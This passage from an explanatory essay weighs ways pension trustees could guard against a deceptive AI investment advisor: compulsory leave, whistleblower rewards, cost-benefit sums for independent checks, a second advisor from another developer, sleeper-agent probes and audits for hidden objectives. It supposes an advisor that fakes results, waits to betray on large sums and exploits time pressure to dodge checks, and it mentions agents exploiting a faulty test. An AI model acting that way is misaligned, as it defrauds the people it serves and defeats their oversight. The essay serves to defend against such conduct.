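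Compulsory leave helps expose frauds that need constant attention. A clerk who steals one customer's payment may cover the gap with the next customer's, then cover that gap with another. If the clerk has to take two weeks off, a substitute is likely to notice the missing money. Similarly, if the trustees suspended their advisor and had another developer's system retest the cash-flow model, they could discover that the advisor had faked its improvements to it. But leave would reveal nothing about an advisor that had been honest so far and was waiting to deceive them, because it would have no fraud to cover up yet. Leave would still show whether the fund could manage without the advisor, which matters because trustees who depend on an advisor are in a poor position to reject its advice.

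An auditor who has missed a fraud for years may be afraid to reveal it, and Bloxham suggests that rotating auditors would reduce that fear. Auditors also have a commercial reason to keep quiet. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that auditors who exposed fraud at American companies were more likely to lose the client than those who did not.

The trustees would benefit most from rotating the people who review the advisor's recommendations. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones, and a reviewer who has approved 1,000 good recommendations may become similarly careless. A new reviewer would be more alert but would know less about the fund.

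### Whistleblowers

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE data, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees have an advantage because they often come across the evidence in their ordinary work.

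Large rewards seem to encourage whistleblowers. Under American law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. In the ACFE data, employers that offered rewards had only slightly smaller losses, perhaps because few offer nearly that much.

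Legal protection has a weaker record. Of the employees whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. The researchers found no evidence that the protections Congress introduced in 2002 had any effect.

An AI advisor that keeps its plan to itself has no colleague who could report it. Another AI agent might notice signs of the plan, and in Vaid's experiments Claude Opus 5.5 reliably reported a faulty test that other agents had exploited. But a copy of the advisor with the same aim would have no reason to report the plan.

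Tips from insiders are a more promising safeguard. Staff at the loan company may know that its borrowers can't pay, and one of the fund's own analysts may doubt the recommendation but hesitate to contradict a system that has always been right. The trustees could give insiders like these a confidential way to report concerns before the fund invests. If the trustees paid 1% of any loss a tip prevented, someone who reported the loan company could receive up to £5 million.

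### What an independent check is worth

Suppose the advisor recommends spending £5 million on an office building. There is a 1% chance that it is deceptive and is using this decision to betray the trustees, who would then lose the whole sum. Their expected loss is £50,000. For £2,000, an independent surveyor can review the purchase and catch 90% of betrayals. In general:

net saving = chance of betrayal × share caught × stakes − cost of the check

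Here the check costs £2,000 and prevents £45,000 of the expected loss, so it saves £43,000 overall. It would be worth buying for any decision above about £222,000. On a £100,000 decision it could prevent at most £900 of the expected loss, so the trustees were right not to pay for it on their small decisions.

The 1,000 earlier successes need not change this sum, because they are no evidence of honesty if deceptive advisors never betray anyone over £100,000. Even if deceivers betrayed people on 0.1% of small decisions, which would put the chance of deception at about 0.4%, the check would still prevent an expected loss of nearly £17,000. The trustees could safely skip it only if deceivers betrayed people on small decisions much more often. At a rate of 0.5%, the check would prevent an expected loss of only about £300.

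These probabilities are invented, but the trustees don't need exact ones. Even if the chance of betrayal were 1 in 1,000, a £2,000 check would prevent an expected loss of £4,500. For the £500 million decision, a full valuation of the loan company might cost £200,000. If it also caught 90% of betrayals, it would be worth buying at any chance of betrayal above about 1 in 2,250.

### A second advisor from a different developer

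Another AI system can review a recommendation in minutes for very little money. The trustees should choose one from a different developer and give it documents they collected themselves. They should not tell it what the first advisor recommended or how often that advisor has been right. They should also keep the two systems from communicating, because the first might persuade the second.

Agreement between AI advisors would be only modest evidence that they are right, because models from different developers share many mistakes. Disagreement is more useful, as in the cross-calibration test of Feinberg and Stewart, but it doesn't show which advisor is wrong, or why.

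Suppose the second advisor objects to 60% of betrayals and 10% of sound recommendations. If 1% of recommendations are betrayals, it will object to 10.5% of all recommendations, and only about 6% of those objections will be to betrayals. The trustees shouldn't reject a recommendation just because the second advisor objects, but they could use its objections to decide when to pay for a human valuer.

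For example, the advisor might recommend a £20 million stake in a private company that would cost £200,000 to value. The expected loss from betrayal is also £200,000, so a valuation that catches 90% of betrayals would cost more than it saved. If the trustees hired the valuer only when the second advisor objected, they would pay £21,000 on average and catch 54% of betrayals, reducing the expected loss by £108,000. For the £500 million decision, they should hire the valuer even if both advisors agree. Waiting for the second advisor to object would save an average of £179,000 in fees but add £1.8 million to the expected loss.

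The second advisor could also have a hidden aim, but probably a different one, so it would have little reason to help the loan company. This is less certain if the developers trained their systems on similar data, or if one trained its model on the other's answers.

### Looking inside the model

Software is easier to inspect than a human treasurer because people can examine the calculations behind its answers. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested this kind of inspection on models it had trained to misbehave only after they saw a particular signal. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it processed opposite answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the difference in activity to build a *probe*, a simple formula that gives each new prompt a score. The probe scored a prompt that would trigger misbehaviour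 above a harmless one more than 99% of the time.

This is close to what the trustees need, because the probe could give a warning before the model had done any harm. But Anthropic had planted the misbehaviour, which may have made it easy to detect. Inspectors might also have to show the model a convincing £500 million decision, because if it misled users only about very large sums, its internal activity might look normal the rest of the time.

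*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to a real investigation. The researchers trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The trustees, like the fourth team, can only question the model. They could ask the developer to let an independent laboratory inspect it, and to repeat the inspection whenever the model changes. As with auditors, it would help if the developer did not choose the inspectors or decide whether to rehire them.

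### The costs of checking

Checks sometimes reject good advice. Suppose a sound £5 million recommendation would earn the fund £200,000 more than its next best option, and the surveyor rejects 5% of sound recommendations. These errors cost an average of £9,900 per recommendation checked, which reduces the net saving from £43,000 to about £33,000. If the surveyor rejected more than about 22% of sound recommendations, the fund would do better without the check.

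Delay is expensive too. If the seller would raise the price by £40,000 while the surveyor worked, the check would no longer be worth its cost. The trustees can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by arranging valuers in advance. A deceptive advisor could still exploit it by recommending investments that seem to need a quick decision.

A more basic objection is that the checker may be less able than the advisor. If AI forecasters match the best human ones, a human valuer who disagrees with the advisor may be wrong. But checking can be easier than advising, as when a surveyor who could not have found the building can still see that its roof leaks.

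*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can judge advisors who know more than they do. Two AI models read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. Human judges who had not read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. However, the judges could see which quotations from the story were genuine, while the trustees have no similar way to check whether property borrowers will repay in seven years. When neither the trustees nor anyone they can hire can judge a recommendation, the trustees can still limit how much they invest.

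### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

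The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set the price of their life insurance, but not systems that advise pension funds on investments. Trustees of a British fund have an older duty under the Pensions Act 1995 to obtain and consider proper written advice on whether an investment is satisfactory before they make it. The advice has to come from someone with suitable qualifications or experience, so an AI's recommendation alone would probably not be enough. But this requirement would not add a real check if a qualified adviser approved the loan company because the AI had always been right.
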